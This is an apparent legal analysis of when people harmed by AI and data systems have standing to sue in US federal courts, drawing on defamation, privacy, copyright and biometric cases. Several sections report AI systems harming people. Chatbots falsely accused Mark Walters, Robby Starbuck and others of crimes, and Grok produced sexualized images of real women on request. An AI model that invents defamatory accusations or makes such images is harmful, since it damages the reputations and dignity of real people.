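Marco Fernandez returned from a Navy deployment in 2018 and applied to rent at Dorsey Ridge, a housing complex in Maryland. The owner bought a screening report on him from RentGrow. The first page recommended rejecting him because of criminal records that turned out not to be his. It also listed "1 possible match in OFAC name search", and the last section identified the match as a man from Zapopan, Mexico, with links to a drug trafficking organization. Dorsey Ridge turned Fernandez down, then accepted him two days later when he explained that the criminal records were someone else's.

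Porsche Kemp, the senior property manager who had reviewed the report, testified that she wasn't sure what OFAC was and did not know whether she had ever looked at that section of a screening report. The trial judge thought this didn't matter, because RentGrow had sent the report to a third party. The Fourth Circuit disagreed. In *Marco Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc*, Rushing (2024) held that a false entry damages a reputation only if somebody reads it and understands what makes it defamatory. Rushing also ruled against Opiotennione a year later.

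A plaintiff doesn't always need a witness who remembers reading the words. Rushing accepted that a court can presume that people read a newspaper with a large circulation, and that a business probably looks at a report it has requested and paid for. Kemp's testimony contradicted that second inference in Fernandez's case. Rushing also left open the possibility that the false match could have harmed Fernandez without anyone reading it, if it had lowered a score that Dorsey Ridge relied on. That argument didn't help Fernandez because RentGrow's recommendation did not take OFAC matches into account.

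Judge Paul Niemeyer agreed with the result but thought the case was close. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court had found an injury for all 1,853 people without evidence that each recipient had read the alert, and Fernandez could fairly say that his report had gone to a third party too. Rushing answered that nobody had raised the point in *TransUnion*. Her reading fits Kavanaugh's remark about documents that people process but don't read, and she cited similar decisions by the appeals courts based in New York and Chicago. Her approach makes class actions harder, though, because each recipient may have read a different part of the report. The panel threw out the order allowing Fernandez to represent a class and told the trial judge to reconsider it.

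### When the information is true

If a chatbot reveals a woman's real diagnosis, or a company lets her driver's license number leak, the closest traditional harm is the public disclosure of private information. Defamation doesn't apply because the information is true.

The Fourth Circuit compared a data breach with that harm in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company*. When someone typed a name, address and date of birth into Elephant's website, the site filled in the person's driver's license number from a database. The database included people who were not Elephant's customers, and some of their details came from motor vehicle records. Hackers broke in for a few days in the spring of 2022 and compromised the license numbers of nearly three million people. Four of them sued. Christopher Holmes and Jaime Cardenas alleged that they had found their numbers on the dark web, where criminals trade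 stolen data. Trinity Bias and Robert Shaw alleged only that the hackers had obtained their numbers.

Holmes and Cardenas could seek damages, but Bias and Shaw could not. In *Christopher Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company*, Richardson (2025) reasoned that the traditional harm occurs when sensitive information becomes accessible to many people, which Holmes and Cardenas had alleged. As far as the complaint showed, only a few hackers could see Bias's and Shaw's numbers, and Richardson thought a private disclosure was different in kind from a public one, not just smaller. Bias and Shaw had also spent time checking their accounts, and Shaw had felt anxious, but Richardson would not count the time or the anxiety as an injury without an imminent threat.

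Elephant argued that it hadn't disclosed anything, because the hackers had taken the numbers. Richardson replied that *TransUnion* compares harms, not the elements of legal claims. Publication matters in defamation because nobody's reputation suffers until somebody else hears the accusation. Other elements concern what the defendant did or intended and don't change what happened to the victim. He gave the example of a person locked in a storage closet for a day. The harm is the same if whoever locked the door did it by accident, so the victim has standing, even if an accident doesn't make anyone liable for false imprisonment.

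The federal appeals court in Chicago had ruled the other way in 2023 on nearly identical facts, reasoning that a license number is neutral and not embarrassing. Richardson pointed out that the traditional rule also protects tax returns, which aren't necessarily embarrassing either, and that Congress passed a law to protect motor vehicle records. A plaintiff whose leaked information is sensitive but not embarrassing may therefore have standing in Virginia but not in Illinois. Someone whose medical history or sexual life becomes public should have an easier time establishing standing in both states, because the tort has always mainly concerned such information.

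### Applying the rule to a chatbot

Daniel, an imaginary bookkeeper in Ohio, has no criminal record. When people ask about him, a chatbot sometimes answers that he went to prison for stealing from a client.

Daniel probably has standing if a café owner who is thinking of hiring him asks about him and reads this answer. Defamation law requires only one reader other than the subject, and the café owner would understand the accusation that Daniel stole from a client. Daniel doesn't have to show that the café owner hired someone else. Rushing said explicitly that a plaintiff need not prove any additional harm once a third party has read and understood the accusation. In practice, Daniel would have difficulty finding out about the answer, because he has no access to the café owner's conversation.

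The café owner might never read the answer, and might instead use software that collects information about job candidates from several chatbots and scores them out of ten. Daniel would then have to use the other route in *Fernandez* and show that the false conviction lowered his score and that the café owner considered the score. If the café owner hired him without looking at the score, the software would only have processed the falsehood.

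Daniel needs only one reader to have standing, though having many would increase the damages he could claim. Many readers are also harder to prove with a chatbot than with a newspaper. A newspaper prints the same article in every copy, while a chatbot composes each answer separately and may accuse Daniel in one and praise him in another. Proof that ten people saw the false answer in March doesn't establish that anyone saw it in April. Records of the conversations would settle this, and the company would normally have to hand over relevant ones in discovery, if it has kept them. In a class action over many different people, each would need a reader of their own to recover damages. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court denied standing to class members whose lawyers relied on the probability that their credit reports had been sent to someone.

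Daniel's case for standing is much weaker if only he has seen the answer. A defamatory statement that reaches only its subject is not published, so his reputation is intact. He may be very upset, and the majority in *TransUnion* expressly left open whether emotional harm from knowing about a risk of future harm could be enough. But in the Fourth Circuit, Richardson's ruling would require the distress to stem from an imminent harm.

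Having his lawyer type in the question might not solve Daniel's problem. The lawyer is a different person and would understand the accusation, but asked in order to create evidence and is unlikely to think less of Daniel. Courts in defamation cases have often refused to let plaintiffs recover for statements that they or their agents deliberately drew out. A federal judge could reasonably find that the lawyer's test caused no reputational harm. The test is still useful as evidence of what the chatbot was telling other people around that time.

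Finally, perhaps nobody has asked about Daniel, although the chatbot would accuse him if they did. His case would then resemble the letter in the drawer, and would arguably be weaker, since the letter at least exists. Daniel could reply that, unlike a closed drawer, a public chatbot is open to anyone. The New York appeals court rejected a similar argument in a case that Rushing discussed. A bank had delayed recording that the plaintiffs had paid off their mortgage, leaving a misleading record that anybody could look up in a county clerk's office. As far as the court knew, nobody had, so it found no damage to the plaintiffs' reputation.

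The answer may be different for a true secret. In *Holmes*, the license numbers were on the dark web, and the plaintiffs didn't have to show that anyone had bought or looked at them, only that many people could access them. If a chatbot would reveal Daniel's HIV status to anyone who asked, he could argue that the information is already public. A false statement that he had been convicted of a crime would not harm his reputation until someone asked. This difference would be odd, but it follows from the two traditional harms, since reputation depends on what other people think and privacy depends partly on what they can find out. A judge might still distinguish a listing that exists as text from an answer that a model has yet to produce, which Richardson did not have to consider.

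### Walters v. OpenAI

People have begun to sue over false outputs, but mostly in state courts, where Article III does not apply. The best-known case began when Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the suit, and nobody had accused him of this.

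Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court in June 2023. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT's output was not publication, that Riehl did not and could not understand it as defamatory, and that Walters was a public figure who could not prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Judge Tracie Cason denied the motion in January 2024. Brown and Hummel (2024), in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, took her ruling as a warning to companies that they may be liable for AI errors.

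In May 2025, after discovery, Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* attributes the ruling to the lack of actual malice. Cason also held that Walters had no damages to recover and that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings that it makes mistakes and Riehl's own reasons for doubt.

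None of this was a ruling on standing, but two of OpenAI's arguments would be relevant to standing in a similar federal case. The first is that an output is not publication at all. If so, nobody described by a chatbot can use the comparison with defamation. That argument seems weak when someone like Riehl has asked a question and read the answer. The second argument, about understanding, is more interesting. Riehl knew what embezzlement was, whereas Kemp didn't know what OFAC was, but Riehl soon concluded that the accusation was false. *TransUnion* describes the harm of defamation as a loss of "credit or fame", and it isn't obvious that Walters lost either if the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it.

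He probably would have had standing even if no reader believed the accusation. Kavanaugh wrote that the law generally presumes harm from publication for some kinds of libel and slander, and Rushing required a reader who understood the accusation but did not say the reader had to believe it. The damages would depend partly on whether anyone believed it. Neither judge was considering a skeptical reader, though, so a defendant could still argue that disbelief defeats standing.

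Disclaimers are more clearly a question for the merits, because they affect how a reasonable reader would understand the words. Defendants use them to argue that the output did not state a fact. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, an ongoing collection of posts about these cases, includes the counterargument that a statement can be defamatory even when readers know it may well be wrong. People often repeat rumors they know may be wrong. Fault has even less to do with standing, because whether OpenAI was careless does not change what Riehl read.

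### Other suits over false descriptions

Jeffery Battle, an aerospace consultant, sued Microsoft in federal court in Maryland in 2023 because its Bing search engine had mixed him up with Jeffrey Battle, who had been convicted of plotting to fight against American forces. The judge sent the dispute to private arbitration in October 2024, so the case produced no decision on standing and did not test the Fourth Circuit's rule on a modern AI product.

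Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has much better evidence of harm than Walters had. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, falsely stated that the state attorney general had sued it over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reported that former customers said they had canceled after finding this on Google. One contract was worth $150,000. The company would not need the comparison with defamation to show a concrete injury, because it lost money.

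Google tried to move the case to federal court. The case was eligible because the two companies are from different states and the claim is for more than $75,000, but Google had to move it within 30 days of learning that the claim was that large. Wolf River had sent a letter in March 2025 putting its losses at $24.7 million, and Google waited until June. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota court because Google had missed the deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

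Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, first sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, but later dropped the case. In October 2025 he sued Google in a Delaware state court, alleging that its AI products had called him a child rapist, attributed a criminal record to him, and linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. In extracts from his complaint in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he says the accusations reached his children and colleagues, and that people have approached him about answers they had received from Google.

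Google told the court that Starbuck had misused its tools to produce the statements, and that his suit "fails to name a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, Reuters). The first point resembles the problem of Daniel's lawyer. If Starbuck had been the only person to get these answers, he would have trouble in federal court. But he alleges that other people read them, and a judge has to accept that allegation at the start of a case. Google's second point concerns what those readers believed.

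Judge Meghan Adams let Starbuck's case against Google go ahead on July 24, 2026. Claims Journal (2026) reported that she applied ordinary defamation precedents and put off the newer questions. Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, citing the chatbot itself as his source. Adams declined to reject this theory before discovery. The theory concerns fault, and he could have standing without it.

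Several more cases have followed. Jimmy Keene, whose life inspired the television series *Black Bird*, has sued Google for allegedly telling people that he is a murderer serving a life sentence. Reason counted two further suits, over mischaracterizations rather than pure inventions, as the eighth and ninth of their kind in US courts. PPC Land reported that, as of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages over a chatbot's false statement.

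Even when these cases reach federal court, the company may have little reason to contest standing. A defendant that moves a case from state to federal court must show that the federal court has jurisdiction. Arguing that the plaintiff had no injury would undercut that showing, and would usually send the case back to state court rather than get it dismissed. Standing is more likely to decide a case that the plaintiff files in federal court, especially a class action for statutory damages in which most members can't identify anyone who read the output about them.

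### Sexualized images made with Grok

Around the beginning of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in ordinary photographs. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over images of her. xAI moved the case from state to federal court and sued her in Texas, saying its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. The same month, a woman filed a proposed class action against xAI as Jane Doe in federal court in northern California.

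xAI's opening moves against St. Clair concerned which court should hear her case, not whether she had an injury. She would have a strong answer on injury. The images were on a public social network, so she doesn't have Bias and Shaw's problem that only a few people could see them. The harder task is choosing the traditional harm they resemble. Viewers who know an image is fake won't think she posed for it, which weakens the comparison with defamation. The body in the picture isn't hers, so strictly speaking it reveals no private fact.

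But the historical counterpart doesn't have to be exact. A convincing fake exposes a woman sexually to strangers against her will, which is close to the core of what the public disclosure tort protects against. American courts have also long recognized a separate wrong called appropriation, the use of someone's name or likeness without permission. David Greene, a longtime NPR host, brought a related suit against Google in California state court over AI audio that he says imitates his voice. A federal judge sent the case back to state court because copyright law doesn't cover voices, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026).

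The most difficult case is an image that one user makes and never shares. The image is hard to call defamatory because its only viewer knows it is fake, and it has not been made public. Appropriation fits better, because a person can use someone's likeness for his own purposes without showing it to anybody. A court might also compare the case to intrusion upon seclusion, although the user worked from a photograph that the woman depicted may have posted herself. The *TransUnion* majority was troubled that many of the 6,332 class members would first learn of their injury when a check arrived, and a woman who didn't know about the image would be in much the same position. If she finds out, it may well be because someone else has seen the image, and she would then have better evidence of harm.

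## Data and works held inside a system

Some people object to what a developer did before its AI system produced any output, such as copying their articles, scanning their email or measuring their faces. They often can't point to anything harmful that the system has produced. In December 2026, an appeals court let two news publishers proceed against OpenAI because preparing their articles for training allegedly meant copying them, and courts have long treated unauthorized copying as an injury. People don't own the facts about their lives the way publishers own articles, so those who sue over personal data have usually needed a different argument.

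### The missing bylines

Raw Story Media and AlterNet Media, which have published more than 400,000 news and opinion pieces online, sued OpenAI in federal court in New York in February 2024. They alleged that thousands of their articles had gone into ChatGPT's training data without the author's name, the title or the copyright notice. Section 1202(b)(1) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids anyone to intentionally remove such details, called copyright management information, without permission if they have reason to know that doing so will enable or conceal copyright infringement. Statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a claim over 1,000 articles could be worth at least $2.5 million.

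The publishers did not sue for copyright infringement. Sookman (2024), in *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI*, interpreted this as a tactic to avoid fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. American owners must also register a work before suing for infringement, which is burdensome for a site like Raw Story that publishes at least 40 articles a day. But leaving out infringement made standing harder to show, because the publishers had to explain how a missing byline in a file no reader sees had harmed them.

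In her *Decision and Order* of November 7, 2024, Judge Colleen McMahon held that the publishers had not explained it. They had compared their injury to copyright infringement, arguing that both laws let an owner control how later versions of a work differ from the original. McMahon replied that section 1202 gives owners no such control. OpenAI could copy every article on their sites without violating that section if it left the bylines and notices in place. She also doubted that removing a name from a work, without showing the result to anyone, was a traditional wrong. The publishers had not alleged that ChatGPT had given anyone an uncredited copy, so their position was much like that of the people in *TransUnion* whose false alerts never left the company's files.

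The publishers had also asked for an order removing the stripped articles from OpenAI's training sets. OpenAI conceded that if ChatGPT reproduced an article without credit in an answer, the harm would resemble several traditional ones, such as unfair competition. McMahon thought such an answer unlikely, because ChatGPT was trained on a scrape of most of the internet and the publishers' figures on plagiarism concerned an earlier version.

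The judge thought the publishers' real complaint was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying. She decided only that section 1202 doesn't address such use, and left open whether it would be an injury.

### A second judge disagrees

Later that month, Jed Rakoff, another judge of the same court, let the news site The Intercept proceed with nearly the same claim. In the opinion he issued the following February, Rakoff (2025) reasoned that authors' particular rights have changed over time but the interest behind them has not. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2025) quotes his conclusion that The Intercept's injury involved "the same kind of property-based harms traditionally actionable in copyright". The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World noted that Rakoff did not mention McMahon's decision.

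Each opinion has a weak point. McMahon compared what the two statutes forbid, but *TransUnion* requires judges to compare harms. Rakoff compared harms, but so generally that almost any new right for authors would pass, and the *TransUnion* majority warned judges against loosening the test to suit modern ideas about who should be able to sue.

The Intercept's account of how the bylines disappeared was more useful to Raw Story than Rakoff's reasoning about property. According to the opinion on FindLaw, The Intercept alleged that OpenAI had built its training sets with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, which extract the main text from web pages. Newspaper can also extract the author and title, but OpenAI allegedly chose not to use that feature so that the output would match that of Dragnet, which can't. If so, the programs made new files that never contained the bylines, and nobody deleted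 them from the articles.

Raw Story and AlterNet asked McMahon to let them file an amended complaint. In its reply, Raw Story (2025) described the new complaint as largely identical to The Intercept's, with an added theory that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself. McMahon refused. The case then moved to Judge Sidney Stein, who had taken over the copyright suits against OpenAI from around the country. In April 2025, in an opinion for the Southern District of New York (2025), Stein had found that other news publishers had standing to bring such claims. One of them, The New York Times, still lost its section 1202(b)(1) claim against OpenAI because it had not alleged enough to state one. Raw Story pointed out to Stein that every other group of plaintiffs in the combined litigation had survived a challenge to standing on this kind of claim, but in June 2025 he declined to reconsider the dismissal.

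### The Second Circuit's decision

The publishers appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. At the argument in March 2026, one judge was surprised that OpenAI's lawyer couldn't say whether the company's system had copied the articles while removing the credits, as Keller (2026) reported in *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance*.

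On December 4, 2026, the court ruled two to one for the publishers. Judge Richard Wesley wrote the majority opinion, according to *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI allegedly extracted the articles' text to remove the credits, and Wesley reasoned that this extraction made copies of the articles. Copying without permission is a traditional form of copyright infringement, so on this reasoning the publishers suffered a concrete injury when the extraction program ran, even if ChatGPT never repeats any of their text.

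History supports this comparison fairly well. The first federal copyright statute, in 1790, made an infringer pay fifty cents for every unauthorized sheet found in his possession, half of it to the author. He was liable even if the sheets never reached a reader, unlike the writer of a defamatory letter.

Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, although ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces skeptical Second Circuit panel in Raw Story Media appeal* (2026) reported that he had seemed skeptical of OpenAI at oral argument. He argued that the publishers would have suffered the same harm even if the copyright information had stayed attached. OpenAI's *Brief of Defendants-Appellees* (2025) had similarly argued that any harm from copying was not traceable to the violation of section 1202.

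Suppose two companies copy the same article for training, and only one of them drops the byline. Only that company has violated section 1202. Both made a copy, though, so copying can't be what makes that company's conduct worse. This is a strong objection, and it is close to McMahon's remark that OpenAI could copy everything without breaking this law.

The strength of the objection depends on how a court describes the conduct that caused the injury. If OpenAI's conduct was omitting the names, the copy would have existed anyway. If its conduct was running a program that copied the text and dropped the names in one operation, the copy was a direct result. The Supreme Court gave some support to the broader description in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), a suit by shareholders in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It traced their injury to what a federal agency had done to their investment,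 not to the legal provision they were challenging. Jacobs could answer that the agency's conduct was itself allegedly unlawful, whereas the publishers chose not to claim that the copying was unlawful.

The majority left "for another day" whether removing the credits is an injury by itself, Faisal reports, so Rakoff's broader theory remains the view of a trial judge. The majority sent the case back with instructions to allow the amended complaint. The Publisher's *Appeals court revives news publishers’ AI suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that authors and book publishers are making similar claims about missing copyright information in their own suits.

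The publishers still have to prove that OpenAI made the copies. A developer that never stored an article might escape this theory, because in 2008 the Second Circuit held that a cable company did not make a copy when its system held pieces of a program for no more than 1.2 seconds. Developers usually keep training sets much longer than that.

### When the copying is the claim

Authors who sue for infringement directly can establish standing more easily. The writers in *Bartz v. Anthropic* sued over the copies of their books that Anthropic had made and kept. They did not allege that the company's chatbot, Claude, had given anyone a copy, and they didn't need to, because each copy Anthropic made was both the injury and the violation. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup went straight to fair use, holding that training on the books was fair but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was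 not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

Like Raw Story, the programmers who sued GitHub over its coding assistant, Copilot, complained about missing credits, in their case from open-source software. In 2023, Judge Jon Tigar held that they could not seek damages because they had not shown that Copilot had reproduced any of their own code. Several of them then supplied examples in which it had. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, programmers in New York might not need such examples if they could plausibly allege that preparing their code for training had involved copying it and removing the credits.

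### Scattered personal data

Personal data raises a different difficulty because copying a fact about someone is not infringement. Ashley Popa visited the website of a pet supply company, which used a Microsoft program called Clarity to record visitors' clicks and mouse movements. The company had chosen Clarity, so Popa was affected by the program without being its user. She sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law.

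In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit held in *Popa v. Microsoft* that Popa had no standing. The court compared her experience with specific privacy torts rather than with invasion of privacy in general. Those torts require something highly offensive, and Popa had not identified any embarrassing or otherwise private information that Microsoft's program, Clarity, had collected. The court likened Clarity to a store clerk who watches which aisles attract customers. Clarity had recorded Popa's visit to a website, so she did not lose for lack of evidence about what the software did.

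Six months earlier, *Ambriz v. Google* had seemed much more favorable to plaintiffs. Verizon, Hulu and other companies used Google's AI software in their call centers, where it allegedly transcribed conversations and suggested replies to the staff. Callers sued under California's wiretap law, which forbids outsiders to listen in on a call without everyone's consent. Google argued that, like the maker of a tape recorder, it was not an outsider. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed. She held that Google could count as an outsider if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models, whether or not it had done so.

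These decisions are compatible, although Lin treated a mere capability as enough and the Ninth Circuit treated actual recording as too little. Lin was interpreting a wiretap statute and did not rule on standing. A capability may show that a company falls within the statute without showing that anyone has been hurt. A plaintiff in California's federal courts has to satisfy both decisions, though only *Popa* binds other trial judges.

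The facts also differ, because Popa's clicks revealed little about her, while a call to customer service can contain account details or a complaint about a bill. Listening to a private conversation is a long-recognized wrong even if the listener never repeats it. The callers would therefore have a good argument for standing if the software processed their conversations. If they alleged only that Google could have listened, they could not rely on *Ambriz* to establish an injury.

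The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google*, a proposed class action in the same federal court, are users of the defendant's services, unlike most of the people in this report. They allege that in October 2025 Google switched on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, which gave it access to their private messages and attachments. Google has denied changing anyone's settings and says that it doesn't train Gemini on the contents of Gmail. For standing, it matters whether the plaintiffs can plausibly allege that Gemini has already processed their messages, for example to summarize them, or only that the new settings would have let it do so.

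People who email Gmail users from other services are affected non-users, and they can't turn Gemini off. A 2016 case suggests that they could sue if Google actually scanned their messages. In *Matera v. Google*, Judge Lucy Koh held that a man without a Gmail account had standing to challenge Google's scanning of messages to target advertisements. Her decision predates *TransUnion* and *Popa*, so a judge today might ask what the man's messages contained.

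### Faces collected from the internet

Clearview AI gathered billions of photographs from social media and other websites, measured the faces in them and sold police a tool for identifying people. Most of the people in the photographs had never dealt with the company. Many people have sued Clearview under an Illinois statute that restricts what companies may do with face scans and fingerprints.

In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), the best-known ruling on standing for people whose data an AI system holds, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that Melissa Thornley had not alleged a concrete injury. Thornley wanted that result because she was trying to avoid federal court. She had sued in an Illinois state court, and Clearview had moved the case. Her complaint covered only Illinois's ban on selling or profiting from biometric data, and she had limited her proposed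 class to people who had suffered no injury beyond the violation itself. The Seventh Circuit accepted those limits and sent the case back to state court, without holding that scanning a person's face without consent is harmless.

A ruling from the previous year, however, supports standing. In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), a worker had to give her fingerprint to buy food from a vending machine in her office cafeteria. The Seventh Circuit held that she had standing because the machine's owner had taken her fingerprint without the informed consent that the statute requires. The judges compared this to a trespass, which is a wrong even if the trespasser does no damage. The same reasoning covers a person whose face Clearview measured without giving them a chance to refuse. Other suits against Clearview stayed in federal court and ended in a settlement, approved in March 2025, in which the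 company promised the class a 23% stake.

### Is property the difference?

The publishers won with a comparison to copying, and the Seventh Circuit compared a fingerprint scan to trespass. Courts may be more comfortable with interests that resemble property, which would explain the pattern. An owner has the right to exclude others, so an intrusion is complete as soon as someone crosses the boundary. A written article also has an identifiable owner and often a market price. OpenAI has paid some news companies for licenses, which makes it easier to see what Raw Story lost. Popa's clicks had no clear boundary, and the store could hardly have run its website without receiving most of them.

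The explanation works less well on closer inspection. McMahon heard the argument from property and rejected it, and Tigar required an output even though programmers own their code. The callers in *Ambriz* and the email senders in *Matera* have strong arguments for standing without owning the conversation in any ordinary sense. Nor is commercial value enough by itself, since data about clicks is valuable to advertisers. (In a 2020 case about Facebook's tracking of users who had logged out, the Ninth Circuit did let them sue for a share of the profits, but it relied on a California rule that gives people a stake in profits unjustly earned from their data.)

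A better explanation is that some traditional wrongs, such as copyright infringement, trespass and eavesdropping, are complete when the defendant takes, copies or listens, while others, such as defamation, require an audience. Property interests tend to support standing because most wrongs against property don't require an audience. A privacy interest can support standing equally well if the intrusion itself is serious enough, as when someone listens to a private call or scans a face.

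Suppose a photographer takes a portrait of Nora, a teacher, and posts it online with her permission. A developer copies the portrait into a training set, and nobody ever sees the copy. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so he can point to the copy as his injury. Nora owns nothing in the picture, although it shows her face. If the developer also measures her face to identify her, she can make the comparison with trespass that succeeded in *Bryant*. If it only stores the picture among millions of others, she probably has no standing, because the portrait was already public and the developer has learned nothing private about her.

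## Linking the harm to a hidden system and to other people's decisions

A person in Nora's position might never learn that a developer had copied her portrait. Similarly, people who are turned down for jobs, apartments or insurance payments often have trouble finding out whether software was involved. Those who learn that it was may then have to explain why the software's maker should answer for a decision that an employer or landlord made.

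Both difficulties concern traceability. An applicant can't trace her rejection to a program that nobody ran on her application, and she will struggle to do so if the landlord would have rejected her anyway.

### Suing without knowing what the software did

Under the Supreme Court's decisions in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), plaintiffs must state facts that make their claim plausible. The judge assumes those facts are true, ignores bare conclusions such as "the company discriminated against me", and asks whether the facts support a reasonable inference that the defendant broke the law. In *Twombly*, customers accused telephone companies of conspiring to stay out of each other's territories. The Court found the complaint insufficient because each company could have stayed out for its own reasons.

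If a rental applicant alleges only that a landlord's AI rejected her because she is Hispanic, a judge would probably dismiss the case. Her case would be stronger if she could add that the rejection arrived at two in the morning, three minutes after she applied, that the landlord's website names its screening product, and that a white friend with a similar income and rental history got an apartment there the same week. The timing suggests software, the website identifies it, and the friend's success gives some reason to suspect discrimination. Mobley used the timing of his rejections similarly.

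In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), the Second Circuit held that plaintiffs may allege facts they believe but can't confirm when only the defendant has the information, though they still need some basis for the belief.

*Twombly* and *Iqbal* were about whether the plaintiffs had a valid legal claim, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about applying them to standing. The Ninth Circuit called the two decisions ill-suited to standing in *Maya v. Centex* (2011). The First Circuit applied them to standing in *Hochendoner v. Genzyme* (2016), a case about a rationed drug.

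The disagreement came up in *Vargas*, where a white friend's search on Facebook showed housing advertisements that Vargas's did not. Landlords could use Facebook's targeting tools only on paid advertisements, and Vargas had not alleged that the ones her friend saw were paid. The Ninth Circuit majority inferred from the amount of paid advertising on the site that at least one of them was paid. If Vargas couldn't prove this later, the majority wrote, she would lose on the merits and not for lack of standing. Judge Owens, citing *Twombly* and *Iqbal*, thought the plaintiffs needed to allege more. He pointed out that Facebook labels paid advertisements "Sponsored", and that the plaintiffs had not ruled out an ordinary explanation, such as a shortage of suitable homes on Facebook.

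Facebook's parent company, Meta, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the plausibility standard applies to allegations of standing. It argued that the plaintiffs had not alleged that any housing matching their "often plainly unrealistic" criteria existed, according to MediaPost's *Supreme Court Turns Away Meta In Battle Over Housing Ads*. The justices declined to hear the case on February 20, 2024, as Mealey's reported in *High Court Won't Hear Meta's Appeal Over Standing In Biased Housing Ads* (2024). They gave no reasons, and declining to hear a case does not mean the Court agrees with the ruling below.

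The answer may matter less than it seems. The *Vargas* majority itself asked whether its inference about paid advertisements was "plausible". The judges disagreed more about how much a person can reasonably know about advertisements that a company has kept from her.

### When the company denies using the software

A defendant can also submit evidence that the plaintiff has no standing, which is called a factual attack. The plaintiff can then no longer rely on her complaint and has to answer with evidence, possibly before she has seen any of the company's records.

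The health insurer Cigna made such an attack in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Six patients sued over PxDx, a system that allegedly let Cigna's doctors reject payment requests in batches without opening the patients' files. They alleged that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Suzanne Kisting-Leung wanted Cigna to pay for an ultrasound that she said its policy covered.

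All six plaintiffs alleged that PxDx had processed their claims. Cigna disputed this for Kisting-Leung and two others, Christina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, stated under oath that Cigna sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and had no such letters on file for these three. Bredlow's denial had cited a missing or invalid billing code, which is not obviously a medical judgment.

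In the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd applied the summary judgment standard to whether Cigna had used PxDx on the patients, because that question was also part of their legal claim. Under that standard, any genuine dispute about the facts would have let their lawsuit claims proceed, but the three patients offered no evidence. They objected that Kessel had used words like "typically" when discussing the code Cigna had used to deny their insurance claims. Drozd replied that Kessel's statement about the letters was unequivocal.

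Drozd held that all six patients had standing to claim unpaid benefits because that claim concerned the denial itself, regardless of how Cigna had reached its decision. (He dismissed the claim on other grounds.) Their remaining claims, for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, concerned the use of PxDx. The three patients lacked standing for those because, on the evidence before Drozd, PxDx had played no part in their denials.

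The three patients had alleged that Cigna routinely failed to tell people about PxDx. If that was true, the lack of a letter was very weak evidence that PxDx had not reviewed their claims. But they had nothing to support the allegation, and one of their fellow plaintiffs, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claim.

A plaintiff in this position can ask for jurisdictional discovery, which is limited to facts that bear on the court's power to hear the case. The request here could be quite small, perhaps the processing records for three people and an hour of questions for Kessel. In *Laub v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that judges should ordinarily allow such discovery when the parties dispute the relevant facts or a better factual record is needed. Judges can still refuse a request based only on a hunch.

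General discovery came too late to help Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow with these claims. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh were then the only plaintiffs, and they expected to seek class certification in October. The parties also disagree about whether PxDx is an "algorithm", which Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to the complaint.

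### Notices that reveal a screening report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act sometimes gives people the evidence they need. A landlord, lender or insurer that turns someone down partly because of a consumer report must give them an adverse-action notice that says so and names the company that supplied the report. The recipient then has 60 days to request a free copy and may dispute errors in it. An employer must provide a copy before it acts on the report.

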